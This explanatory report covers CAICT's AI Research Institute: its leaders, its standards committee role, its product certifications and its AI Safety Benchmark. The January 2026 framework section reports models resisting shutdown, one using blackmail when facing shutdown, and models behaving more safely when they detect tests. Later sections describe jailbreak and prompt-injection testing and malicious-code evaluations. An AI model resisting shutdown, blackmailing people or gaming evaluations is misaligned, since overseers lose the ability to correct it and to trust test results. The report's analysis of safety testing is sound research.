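# The CAICT Artificial Intelligence Research Institute: its leaders and its safety work

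## Who leads the institute and how it advises the ministry

The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (人工智能研究所) is a division of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its staff help write technical standards for AI, assess AI products, test large models (models with very many parameters, such as the ones behind chatbots) and work with companies on voluntary safety pledges. The director, Wei Kai (魏凯), worked on blockchain and big data before AI. The institute is not a regulator, and any influence it has on Chinese AI policy comes through the ministry or industry, so the organisations around it matter about as much as its own staff.

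### The ministry, the academy and the bodies around the institute

MIIT makes policy for manufacturing, telecoms and software, and CAICT does research for it in all these areas. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's profile, *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, the academy supports national strategy, policy, testing and certification in fields from mobile networks to connected cars. As president, Yu Xiaohui is responsible for all of CAICT's work, of which AI is one part among many, while Wei is responsible for the AI institute.

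Two other organisations often appear alongside CAICT. The larger is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and research organisations whose secretariat is at CAICT. It had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey that looked for Chinese bodies resembling the American and British AI safety institutes. The survey discusses CAICT and AIIA together because the relevant work of one so often involves the other.

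The second is the MIIT Key Laboratory for AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation. Key laboratories carry out research under the direction of a Chinese ministry, and the ministry-level ones rank below the better-known State Key Laboratories. This one specialises in evaluating AI systems, and CAICT houses it. An expert told the survey's researchers that the laboratory handles technical implementation for some AI topics under CAICT's management. Every description they found of its work also featured CAICT prominently, so they stopped treating it as a separate organisation.

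That seems the right reading, but it is still difficult to attribute work to the institute. A test or pledge may carry the name of the academy, the alliance or the laboratory without mentioning the institute. Work credited to CAICT was not necessarily done by Wei's staff, because other CAICT institutes and departments also have an interest in AI. Its Intellectual Property and Innovation Development Center, for instance, led work on a compliance guide for large models in 2024.

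### One word for safety and security

Much of the institute's work concerns *ānquán* (安全), a word that covers both safety (a system not harming people) and security (protecting a system or a state from attack). A Chinese "AI ānquán" committee could therefore deal with chatbots that give dangerous advice, with stolen data, with political content, or with all of these.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan, who found that the Communist Party's stock phrase about AI being "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Readers who know Western debates about runaway AI will take the phrase to refer to that risk, which its drafters may not have meant.

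Chinese specialists can distinguish security from safety when they need to. In describing international standards work, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use *zìbǎo ānquán*, roughly "self-protecting ānquán", for security and *wúhài ānquán*, "harmless ānquán", for safety in *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (a report on the development of AI standards worldwide). AIIA uses both words in the English name of its Security and Safety Governance Committee. When a Chinese document uses *ānquán* alone, the list of things it tests or forbids is usually a better guide to the meaning than the title.

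### Wei Kai and the people around him

Wei's documented career begins outside AI. In August 2019 he chaired a group on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. *ITU-T FG DLT outcomes and the way forward* (Wei, 2019) lists the group's meetings from October 2017 onwards. CAICT and Trusted Blockchain Initiatives, where Wei was also secretary-general, hosted the Beijing meeting alongside a "Trusted Blockchain Summit".

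Wei's regular job was vice director of CAICT's Cloud and Big Data Institute. The biography in ITU (2020) describes a research group that did consulting, standardisation, testing and certification, and credits his team with a "Trusted Blockchain" framework. The same method is recognisable in CAICT's work on AI, where it defines what counts as trustworthy, writes that into a standard, tests products against the standard, and takes the standard to an international body. Wei had used the method on blockchain, but he did not introduce it to AI, since CAICT was already evaluating AI systems by 2018.

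ITU's *Biographies* (2021) still listed Wei at the Cloud and Big Data Institute in May 2021. By June 2025 he was speaking at a mobile-industry conference as general manager of the AI institute and head of AIIA's "overall group", according to MWC Shanghai's *Kai Wei*. If ITU kept its page current, he changed posts between those dates. It is unclear in which month he took over, when CAICT founded the institute, and whether anyone directed it before him. He was still director in September 2026, when he led a visit to the cybersecurity company AsiaInfo Security to discuss industry trends and safety governance, according to Yicai's *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), which is based on the company's own announcement.

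The 2025 standards report gives an indirect indication of Wei's views on AI risk. It came out under the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, and Wei led the project jointly with John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association. Five members of the institute wrote it with two people from the conference, and dozens of companies and research bodies contributed, including Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. Because the report is a collective document, it shows positions Wei is willing to support as a project leader rather than his private opinions.

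Hu and colleagues' main criticism is that standards trail the technology. They argue that standards for technical performance develop quickly, while those for safety and governance lag because countries with different approaches to regulation take longer to agree and poorer countries have little say in the working groups. They propose international coordination on standards that work across borders. They also see standards as connecting broad principles to enforceable law. Their Chinese example is the labelling of AI-generated content, where a mandatory national standard supplies the technical detail for rules that four agencies issued in March 2025. Hu and colleagues also interpret the American government's decision to turn its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a shift away from safety oversight. These views suggest that they see AI governance largely as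 a standards problem, as one would expect from people who write standards for a living.

Wei's own reported remarks focus more on industry. In December 2025 he spoke to a ministry committee about faster standards development, demonstration zones and meeting industry's practical needs. *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, summarises the speech without mentioning severe risks from advanced models. One speech at a standards meeting is not enough to conclude that such risks do not concern him.

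Under Wei, Wu Tongning (巫彤宁), a deputy director, has explained government programmes in public, while Hu Naying (呼娜英), the first-named writer of the standards report, works more directly on safety. AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu* places her in the institute's Department of Safety and Governance and lists her as head of the governance group of AIIA's safety committee. Her two posts are an example of how the institute and the alliance overlap, because the same person can develop a position at the institute and gather companies behind it through the alliance.

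### How advice reaches the ministry, and how policy comes back

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that CAICT's experts often publish articles setting out MIIT's perspective on current issues, and that they contribute to policy and legislation. For example, a November 2023 CAICT paper on governing large models surveyed European and American approaches before making recommendations for China.

These texts are hard to use as evidence of influence. When a CAICT article matches what the ministry later does, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers persuaded the officials or the officials had already decided and let the researchers build support for the decision. The articles are much more useful for learning what the ministry thinks than for learning who thought of it first.

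CAICT also supplies statistics on China's AI industry. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024), which announced a new ministry committee, used CAICT figures to put the industry's size at 578.7 billion yuan in 2023, across 4,482 enterprises. CAICT also co-organises AIIA's working group on policy and law, which has held discussions of an AI law drafted by Chinese legal scholars that would require safety assessments for "critical AI". The same group ran a seminar on the legal treatment of risks from artificial general intelligence. Such meetings give companies and academics a route to a ministry think tank, but a record of a meeting does not show that anyone in government acted on it.

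Wu Tongning, a deputy director of the institute, has also explained government policy to industry, which is a different job from advising on it. At an industry conference in October 2026, Wu gave a "policy interpretation" (政策解读) of a special programme to cultivate companies that help others to apply AI. The term is standard in Chinese administration for telling the public and industry what a government measure means and how to respond to it. *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports the talk in a video caption whose headline translates as "for AI to take root, standards must come first". The caption does not identify the agency behind the programme, but it is probably MIIT, judging by who explained it.

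### The ministry's AI standards committee

The institute's part in policy is easiest to document in its work on standards. In December 2024 MIIT set up a technical committee for AI standardisation, MIIT/TC1, to draft and revise standards for AI-related sectors. It was the ministry's first committee of its kind. At its inaugural meeting on 27 December, the committee approved a charter, rules for its secretariat and a list of priorities for 2025, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*.

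The ministry's AI standardization committee originally had 41 members, including senior staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Zheng Zhiming, a mathematician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chairs the committee.

CAICT appears to run the committee's secretariat, which does the daily work. MIIT's plan for setting up the committee, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, proposed attaching the secretariat to CAICT, which would provide working conditions and funding. The people in post a year later fit that proposal. In SESEC's account of the December 2025 meeting, Wei Kai is the committee's secretary-general and Wang Yuntao is director of the secretariat's office, and Hu and colleagues list a contributor of the same name, 王蕴韬, under CAICT. The ministry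 therefore very likely carried out its plan.

Members and working groups review draft standards, and the ministry approves them. A secretariat does not decide what a standard says, but it usually prepares the agenda and sees drafts early. Because this committee handles so many standards, that role gives its secretariat some influence. At the end of 2025, Wei reported more than 800 member organisations in eight working groups. Eighty-eight standards had passed working-group review, and 52 were waiting for ministry approval.

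Wei directs the institute that tests AI products and is also secretary-general of the committee that writes standards for those tests. One of the committee's standards sets out methods for testing "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that operates a robot or another physical body. The text was final but unpublished when Wei's institute ran a first round of tests based on it, under CAICT's Trustworthy AI assessment programme. Six companies completed the round, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. Meanwhile, a working group at the ITU had opened a project to turn the standard into an international one. This overlap between testing and standard-setting is efficient and keeps the standards in touch with practice. It also gives the people who measure compliance a stake in the standards, and companies that want a say in the standards have good reason to stay on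 close terms with them.

Safety was within the committee's remit from the start. The preparatory plan listed five areas of work, the fifth of which was *ānquán* governance, covering the identification and prevention of AI risks, the ethics of technology, data security and information security. The list includes both meanings of *ānquán*, safety and security. In July 2025 the committee followed up with a guide to building a system of AI safety governance standards for the industrial and information technology sectors. Guides of this kind outline the standards that should be written and do not themselves set requirements for companies.

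The 2025 guide expands on one part of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the ministry issued with three other bodies. The *Guidelines* divided AI standards into seven parts, including one on safety and governance, and called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Hu and colleagues describe the 2025 guide as a refinement of the safety part and attribute it to the committee as a whole. CAICT probably runs the committee's secretariat, so its staff very likely contributed to the text, but it is unclear how much of it they drafted.

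Other committees limit what MIIT/TC1 can do on safety. It writes sector standards, which rank below national ones, while a separate cybersecurity committee, TC260, handles national standards on AI safety and security. A third body, under the country's standards regulator, has written more than 80 AI standards and has influence at the International Organization for Standardization. SESEC expects it may end up competing with MIIT/TC1. MIIT/TC1 has easier relations with the China Communications Standards Association, whose AI committee dates from 2018. SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* describes a division of labour between the two committees in July 2025. The association's committee contributes its contacts across industries such as finance and cars, MIIT/TC1 is responsible for the sector standards, and the two carry out preliminary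 reviews of standards together.

### Did a 2019 pledge lead to binding rules?

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2025) argues that AIIA has tended to get involved in issues before China regulates them. In 2019 and 2020, he writes, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an industry "self-discipline joint pledge". In his account, those recommendations became the foundation for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed.

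If Singer is right, CAICT's alliance shaped two of the earliest binding AI rules anywhere. The order of events supports his claim. The pledge dates from 2019, the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes ("deep synthesis" in Chinese law) followed in January 2023. But Singer states the causal link in a single sentence, without further argument. The order of events doesn't prove it, since the party-state might have encouraged the pledge and later written the rules because it was already worried about online content.

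The pledge does little to support his case. Its principles are that AI should "enhance well-being" and that systems should operate safely or securely, and controllably. Companies also agreed to help write standards to achieve those aims. These principles are general enough to fit nearly any later AI rule, so similar language in the regulations would prove little. The separate recommendations are a better place to look for evidence. His claim would be much stronger if they proposed specific measures that later appeared in the rules, such as a filing system for algorithms or labels on synthetic video, and if those measures were not already being discussed elsewhere in government. A record of CAICT staff on the drafting teams would be even stronger evidence.

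The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator and censor, led on both sets of rules and issued them jointly with other agencies, including CAICT's own ministry, MIIT. CAICT could therefore have influenced the text by advising MIIT, which comments on drafts before putting its name to them. But the CAC has its own sources of advice. It manages a separate industry body, the China Cyberspace Security Association, which has working groups on AI safety and includes some of the same companies. The CAC also reviews generative AI products before companies may offer them to the public, a power CAICT does not share.

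Singer's claim is plausible, but the evidence he gives doesn't prove it. Crediting the 2019 work to Wei Kai's institute without further evidence would also be a mistake, because the pledge became public in June of that year and Wei was still presenting himself as chairman of a blockchain group two months later.

This matters because Singer uses the earlier episode as a precedent. He suggests that the Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledge that AIIA presented to Chinese AI companies in December 2024, could also foreshadow regulation. MIIT's backing gives that forecast some separate support. The precedent adds less support than it seems to, at least until someone compares the 2019 and 2020 recommendations with the rules that followed.

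## Reports and product certification since 2018

CAICT has developed its reports on the dangers of AI alongside its tests of AI products since about 2018. The reports describe what makes an AI system trustworthy, and companies can use the tests to advertise their systems as trustworthy.

### Trustworthy AI as something to test

In its early writing, CAICT treated fear of AI as recurring with each wave of the technology. DigiChina's *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) gives extracts from a paper that traces this fear from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

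In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, published a more practical account, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The white paper names stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. It calls for AI to be reliable, controllable and transparent, to protect privacy, to serve a diverse public, and to have someone clearly responsible for it. Most governments and companies had agreed to similar principles by then, and the paper mainly argues that industry now had to build them into products.

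CAICT defines trustworthy AI as a systematic methodology for implementing governance principles (Wang, 2023). In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang Yuntao of CAICT presents four "rulers" for judging a system: whether it resists malicious attacks, whether people can understand its decisions, whether it keeps personal information private, and whether it treats users fairly. Engineers can test for these qualities, for instance by checking a system's robustness or tracing how it reached a result.

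The dangers in Wang's slides are failures of particular products, which a testing organisation can do something about. One example is a face-recognition system that let researchers wearing specially made glasses unlock 19 phones. The policy advice in the 2021 white paper is more forward-looking. It recommends a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), along with more legislation and commercial insurance for AI.

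In 2022 CAICT published an AI safety framework (人工智能安全框架), on which it later based its description of the safety problems companies face. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*, a general survey of the field, made trustworthiness and safety one of its three subjects, after technical advances and practical engineering.

### Large models and the loss of control

ChatGPT changed the list of dangers. In November 2023, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）* (2023), a "blue paper" on governing large models. They argued that regulators could no longer settle the rules once, in advance, because AI was developing in ways that were hard to control, it changed too fast, and its opacity made it hard to hold anyone responsible. ChinAI published an informal English version, *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023).

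According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the blue paper covers a wide range of risks. Language models may reproduce sexist stereotypes from their training data, or help people write code for cyberattacks. People may make demeaning images of one another, and students may get ChatGPT to write their essays instead of learning. Gaps may widen between social groups, companies and countries that can use AI and those that can't.

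The list also includes humans losing control of AI systems. The blue paper connects this risk to the fact that developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. It cites researchers who warn that a powerful enough model could surpass human intelligence and become "the dominant force on Earth", with catastrophic results. "Control" here includes people's control over the machines as well as the state's.

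This is a clear statement of a frontier risk (severe harm from the most capable models) from a ministry think tank, but it relays other people's warnings and adds no tests. It also isn't evidence of what Wei Kai's staff thought, because the cover credits CAICT's Policy and Economics Institute and an algorithm-safety laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A month later, another CAICT white paper, on global digital governance, mentioned concern about "extinction risk" but did not discuss it in detail.

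A different part of CAICT still handled work on trustworthy AI at that point. *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023 年）* (2023), on trustworthy large models, came from the AI company SenseTime and CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute. Wei had previously worked at that institute, so the AI institute may well have inherited this work from it. The report's concerns, which include security flaws, privacy leaks, bias and misuse, are closer to those of 2021 than to the blue paper's.

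A year later the AI institute published a report on governing AI risk under its own name, *人工智能风险治理报告（2024 年）* (2024). It offers companies a four-step sequence of setting up governance for the whole system, identifying risks, assessing them and responding. CAICT also produced a blue paper on AI governance in 2024, and its next big safety report drew on both.

In November 2025, CAICT published a safety research report that included a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. In the test, 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. It arises because a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the working may contain things that the answer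 leaves out. The report also described a discovery by Peking University researchers that an innocuous phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly.

### The January 2026 framework

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025 年）* (2026), a 44-page report on AI safety governance, is the fullest of the series. It carries the academy's name but uses test data from the institute. It starts with the economic argument that unsolved safety problems have become a serious obstacle to getting the benefits of AI, and that companies need a scheme they can put into practice.

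The scheme covers both management and technology at three stages: developing a model, deploying it in a system, and using it. Management here means rules, responsible staff, risk assessments and audits. The table gives the main measures at each stage.

| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set safety goals and limits on acceptable risk; build risk assessment into each project | Screen training data; train the model to refuse harmful requests; attack it in tests; check for false statements and deception |
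| Deployment | Prefer local installation in sensitive fields such as finance and medicine; test before launch and update afterwards | Secure the cloud servers and software frameworks; audit code; filter harmful requests |
| Use | Track risks in each line of business; follow filing and labelling rules | Control access; watermark output; verify identities; monitor for incidents and for users' emotional dependence |

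The stages matter because a company that buys a model, such as a bank, can't inspect the training data or change how the developer trained the model. It has to rely on filters and other controls added afterwards, which CAICT acknowledges cannot properly deal with risks inside the model itself. For problems that no single company can solve, the report recommends common benchmarks, voluntary commitments and information sharing. To help share information, CAICT has built a database of AI vulnerabilities, to which security firms and independent hackers can report flaws.

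The chapter on risks covers deception and shutdown resistance. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being switched off in 7 of 100 trials, despite being instructed to allow it. It also cites a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs when facing shutdown. A further study found that some models behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested. This is especially awkward for CAICT, because a model that behaves well only when tested could get a good result without being safe.

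CAICT suggests ways to catch such a model. Testers can confuse it about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't adjust its behavior to fit. They can disguise a test as a routine task to see whether it has been hiding dangerous abilities, especially in chemistry and biology. They can also monitor its written reasoning as well as its answers. The examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and other outside groups, and the report describes no CAICT test for deception. The report does include the institute's own data on hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), which show rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media.

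The closing passage discusses the distant future, when AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware. The report says it is hugely uncertain whether AI's behaviour would then agree with humanity's core interests. It calls for research on systems that are safe by design, governance that involves both government and the public, and more international cooperation. CAICT's general survey of the industry from the same month, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), is much more optimistic about the same prospect and describes AI turning from an "intelligent tool" into a "symbiotic partner".

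About two of the safety report's 44 pages, on a generous count, cover deception, shutdown resistance, tests for both, and superhuman AI. About seven pages cover case studies from finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms, on subjects such as a bank's filters for its customer-service chatbot and a coal mine's second check on a model's instructions. Most of the remaining pages on risk and practice also concern ordinary commercial use.

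This balance is defensible in a report for industry. A hospital with an unreliable model needs help now, and few of the companies reading will ever train a frontier model. The report is less convincing when it places fundamental risks in the remote future, because thirty pages earlier it cites experiments in which existing models resisted shutdown. It also tells developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, with OpenAI's policy as an example. CAICT has better evidence of the danger than it had in 2023 and more ideas for measuring it, but it still proposes no level of risk at which developers should stop.

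### How an assessment works

CAICT runs its Trustworthy AI assessments (可信AI评测) in rounds, each for a type of product, and companies register after it announces a round. The product type can be narrow and commercial. For example, CAICT recently opened a first round for AI platforms that handle marketing and customer service.

Testers then measure the product against a standard. The best-documented example is the assessment of datasets for training AI, which the institute described in a public statement in November 2026. Testers use a national standard for evaluating high-quality datasets and an MIIT industry standard for assessing AI data quality, YD/T 6486-2025. An assessment takes a month to a month and a half on average. The client receives a report with quality scores, an analysis of problems and suggestions for improvement, according to The Paper's *个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026). The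 statement mentions organisations that commission a report, which suggests a paid service, but The Paper gives no price.

CAICT's safety assessments for 2026 follow a similar process. Companies registered for tests in June and July, after which CAICT was to issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI lists five categories, covering the safety of models, development platforms, applications and infrastructure, and the use of AI to improve security. The tests include ones for AI smartphones and for models that write code.

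Companies can advertise good results. In March 2024 the trade press reported in a headline that a Baidu product had reached the "highest level" in CAICT's assessment of knowledge management with large models. Such a result shows only that the product reached that level in that test, and it is not a licence to operate.

In 2021 the ministry laboratory at CAICT tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies, bringing its total to almost 300. By March 2024 CAICT had also evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. These are the latest overall figures in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. More recent numbers cover single rounds, such as the six companies in the robot tests, so the testing programme's current size is uncertain.

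### What a certificate shows

CAICT argues for testing on the grounds that principles alone change little. Wang complains of "empty talk" about trustworthy AI and notes that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. He also reports that some scholars suspect companies of using ethics statements for "moral whitewashing". A test at least turns a vague promise into something an outsider can check. The 2026 safety report adds that tests could establish whether companies do what they say in their voluntary disclosures, and that nobody can compare results from different testers without agreed methods.

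*Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the 2021 assessments had limited relevance to safety. Two of the three categories seemed mainly to measure usefulness, such as the quality of machine translations. The third covered "trustworthiness risk" and included many items on governing content, but the researchers could not find out what kind of content those items covered. Several experts also told them that commercial incentives were an important reason companies took part, since a score helps persuade customers.

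A test can be useful even when companies take it for commercial reasons. Companies also pay for fire-safety certificates to win customers, and the buildings may be safer as a result. But test results are less informative when companies choose which products to enter and the public hears mainly about successes. According to Ding's newsletter, CAICT's tests have found serious risks in Chinese models, but most of the reported results are anonymous. A customer can therefore learn that one product passed without learning which others did badly. Developers also update their models often, so a certificate for an older version may be of little use in judging the current one.

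The 2021 verdict doesn't fully apply in 2026, because CAICT now runs rounds specifically on safety, but it still fits many of the other rounds. For example, a certificate for a marketing platform is evidence about marketing software, even if buyers read more into the word "trustworthy".

On 19 November 2026 the institute warned that certain organisations were offering AI data-quality assessments in CAICT's name. They presented the assessments as part of other services, such as obtaining qualifications to send data abroad or entering data as an asset in company accounts. In its statement, reported by The Paper, the institute said CAICT had authorised nobody to do this work. It added that its own reports are independent, that it promises no particular result, and that it does not obtain qualifications for clients.

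The warning protects companies from fraud and also protects the institute's position as the only legitimate supplier of its own assessments. The Paper lists both inspection and consulting among the institute's duties. To keep its promise of independence, the institute must therefore guard against its own interests as well as impostors, and buyers have little beyond CAICT's reputation by which to judge whether it does.

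## Safety tests for large models since 2024

CAICT's certificates cover one product at a time, and companies choose which products to enter. In April 2024 CAICT began publishing the AI Safety Benchmark, which tests several large models on the same questions. The early rounds mainly checked whether chatbots would produce offensive or illegal text. Later rounds have covered invented facts, malicious code and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). CAICT added deception and loss of control to the test plan in 2026, but it is unclear when it will report results on them.

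### Fangsheng and the AI Safety Benchmark

The benchmark is the safety part of a larger testing system, Fangsheng (方升), named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. Fangsheng also tests models' capabilities and how well they work in applications. CAICT developed it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tianjin University and a state laboratory for cognitive intelligence. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it appears to be the third version of a platform that CAICT launched in 2022 under another name. The safety part first came out separately, and CAICT still publishes its results under the benchmark's own name.

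CAICT built the benchmark with AIIA's safety committee, and in its January 2026 safety report it counted more than 30 organisations as partners. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, partly credits the alliance for the regular updates, because it brings companies in. The drawback is that the test comes partly from an alliance of the industry it examines.

The benchmark as a whole is credited to CAICT and AIIA, and some of the data on hallucination to the institute. The institute's staff were probably involved more widely, since Hu Naying works for both the institute and AIIA's safety committee.

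In a mid-2024 report on Fangsheng, CAICT listed supporting regulation as one of the system's four purposes. It compared the hidden safety risks of AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI "taking over" from humanity. The first rounds of the benchmark included very little that could test whether this fear was justified.

### How a round works

In August 2024, CAICT publicly invited developers to enter models in that quarter's round of tests. It can also test a model without the developer's help if the model is publicly available to download. The first round, in early 2024, covered eight models with between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters. Seven were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and SenseTime's SenseChat, and the eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta.

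Testers then questioned each model, using 7,343 questions in 12 categories in the first round. The full benchmark held 400,000 Chinese-language questions in 2024, some with images or video.

Some questions ask directly for something the model should not provide. In others, testers use an attack method to get around the model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, they might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, they add an instruction meant to override the model's existing ones. CAICT added such attacks to the benchmark's published framework in August 2024. In the last quarter of that year, it tried them on seven language models and nine multimodal ones (models that handle images or other media as well as text), according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding's 2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks. By January 2026, the benchmark had more than a million test items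 and over 20 attack methods.

CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher under attack, meaning the rate tripled. It is hard to know how bad this is without the starting rate, because the rise could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT gave each model in the first round two scores. The responsibility score (负责度评分) is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score (安全评分) also counts questions that the model refuses to answer.

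In an invented example, a model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 700 well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly. Its responsibility score is 70% and its safety score is 90%. The difference between the two scores is the refusal rate, here 20%. A model that refuses every question scores 0% for responsibility and 100% for safety, so the safety score alone would rate a useless model as perfect.

Using two scores is sensible, but CAICT's definitions seem to give a bare refusal no credit towards the responsibility score, even when refusing is the right answer, such as when a user asks how to make a poison. The scores also average over very different harms. If the 12 categories were of equal size, a model that failed every question on dangerous chemicals and no others would still have a safety score of about 92%. It is unclear whether people or another AI model decide which answers count as appropriate.

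CAICT published the first round's scores without matching them to the eight models.

### What the questions cover

The first 12 categories included personal information, corporate secrets, intellectual property, and ethnic, religious and gender bias. Others covered pornography, violence, dangerous chemicals, psychological pressure, "public order and morality" and "anti-human tendencies".

By August 2024 CAICT had divided the benchmark into three groups. The social ethics group covers discrimination, insults, physical and mental health, public morality and "AI consciousness". The data security group covers privacy and company secrets. The "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线) group covers illegal content and politically sensitive content.

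None of the 12 categories in the first round was explicitly political, although "public order and morality" could include some political questions. Where later rounds include politics, a model raises its safety score by declining to discuss a sensitive event, whether or not an accurate answer would harm anyone. A high score could therefore partly reflect how well a model follows Chinese censorship rules, and a foreign reader can't tell how much without results for each category.

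The benchmark's "AI consciousness" items cover "anti-human inclinations" and *quánlì sùqiú* (权利诉求), or "appeals for rights". The first kind probably checks whether a model expresses hostility to people, and the second whether it asks for rights of its own. Ding translated the second as "Appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are both pronounced *quánlì* and differ by one character, and CAICT's chart of the categories had two obvious typing errors elsewhere, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considered whether CAICT had meant "power". It judged "rights" more likely because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase when they discuss AI systems demanding rights.

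The difference matters because a chatbot that asks for rights may mainly confuse its users, while an AI system that seeks power is a central concern of people who worry about losing control of AI. Either way, the items seem to test only what a model writes. A model can write a speech about robot rebellion because its training data included a lot of science fiction, and a model that was pursuing power would have good reason to hide this in a test.

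*AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly describes the first-year benchmark as mostly about ordinary content security, with a few questions relevant to frontier risk.

### Hallucination and malicious code

In mid-2025 Ding found that only CAICT, of the three benchmark developers he checked, still published regular updates. The other two had not updated their tests since January 2024 or earlier. But he thought CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, because the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. He later withdrew part of this criticism because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code. Concordia AI still judged the results published in 2025 to be narrower than the 2024 framework, since they covered only hallucination and code.

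All fifteen models in one set of CAICT's results had hallucination rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. At a forum covered in the *Global Times* article *人工智能幻觉,怎么破?* (2025), Shi Lin (石霖), who heads the institute's work on safety and embodied intelligence, said that developers can reduce hallucination but cannot eliminate it with current model designs. He also called for an industry-wide system for measuring hallucination, so that companies could choose models that hallucinate less.

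CAICT describes two main ways to test for hallucination. Testers compare a model's answers with reference answers or trusted sources to find factual errors. They also check whether an answer contradicts the user's request or the model's earlier statements, which CAICT calls failures of faithfulness. Multimodal models can also mismatch words and pictures, which may partly explain why the institute found much higher hallucination rates for them than for language models. CAICT presents these tests as a general method, and it is unclear how closely the institute followed it to get its own figures. The rates also depend on how hard the questions were, so a 10% rate on a difficult test does not mean that 10% of everyday answers are false.

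To build its tests on code, CAICT takes pieces of real open-source software, turns them into risky samples, and uses attack methods to write malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, 14 types of task and 13 attack methods.

In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The full results came out in November, and *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, gives their main figures.

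| Task | What CAICT measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Attempts in which non-experts obtained working attack code | 32.7% |
| Writing code from a description | Outputs that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% |
| Writing code from a description | Rejection rate under advanced prompt attacks | Below 40% |
| Rewriting existing code | Malicious requests that the models resisted | 53.7% |

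The code tests come closer than the chatbot questions to measuring a dangerous capability, because CAICT also considered whether the attack code worked and how much editing it needed. Those details help in judging whether a model could turn an amateur into a competent attacker. A chatbot question on dangerous chemicals can show that a model was willing to answer, but not that its recipe would work.

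Working code is only one step in a cyberattack. PACEbench, a test from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, required models to find weak points across several machines and get past real defences. In late 2025 its developers reported that seven leading models could exploit some simple weaknesses, but none could get past defences such as a web application firewall. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to the current danger. CAICT's tests measure the attacker's tools but leave out the defences, so PACEbench's method would be a good addition to them.

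### Version 2.0 and agents

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026, although its January report dates the new framework to 2025. The report lists five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Protection seems to mean resistance to attacks. Scenario safety covers particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.

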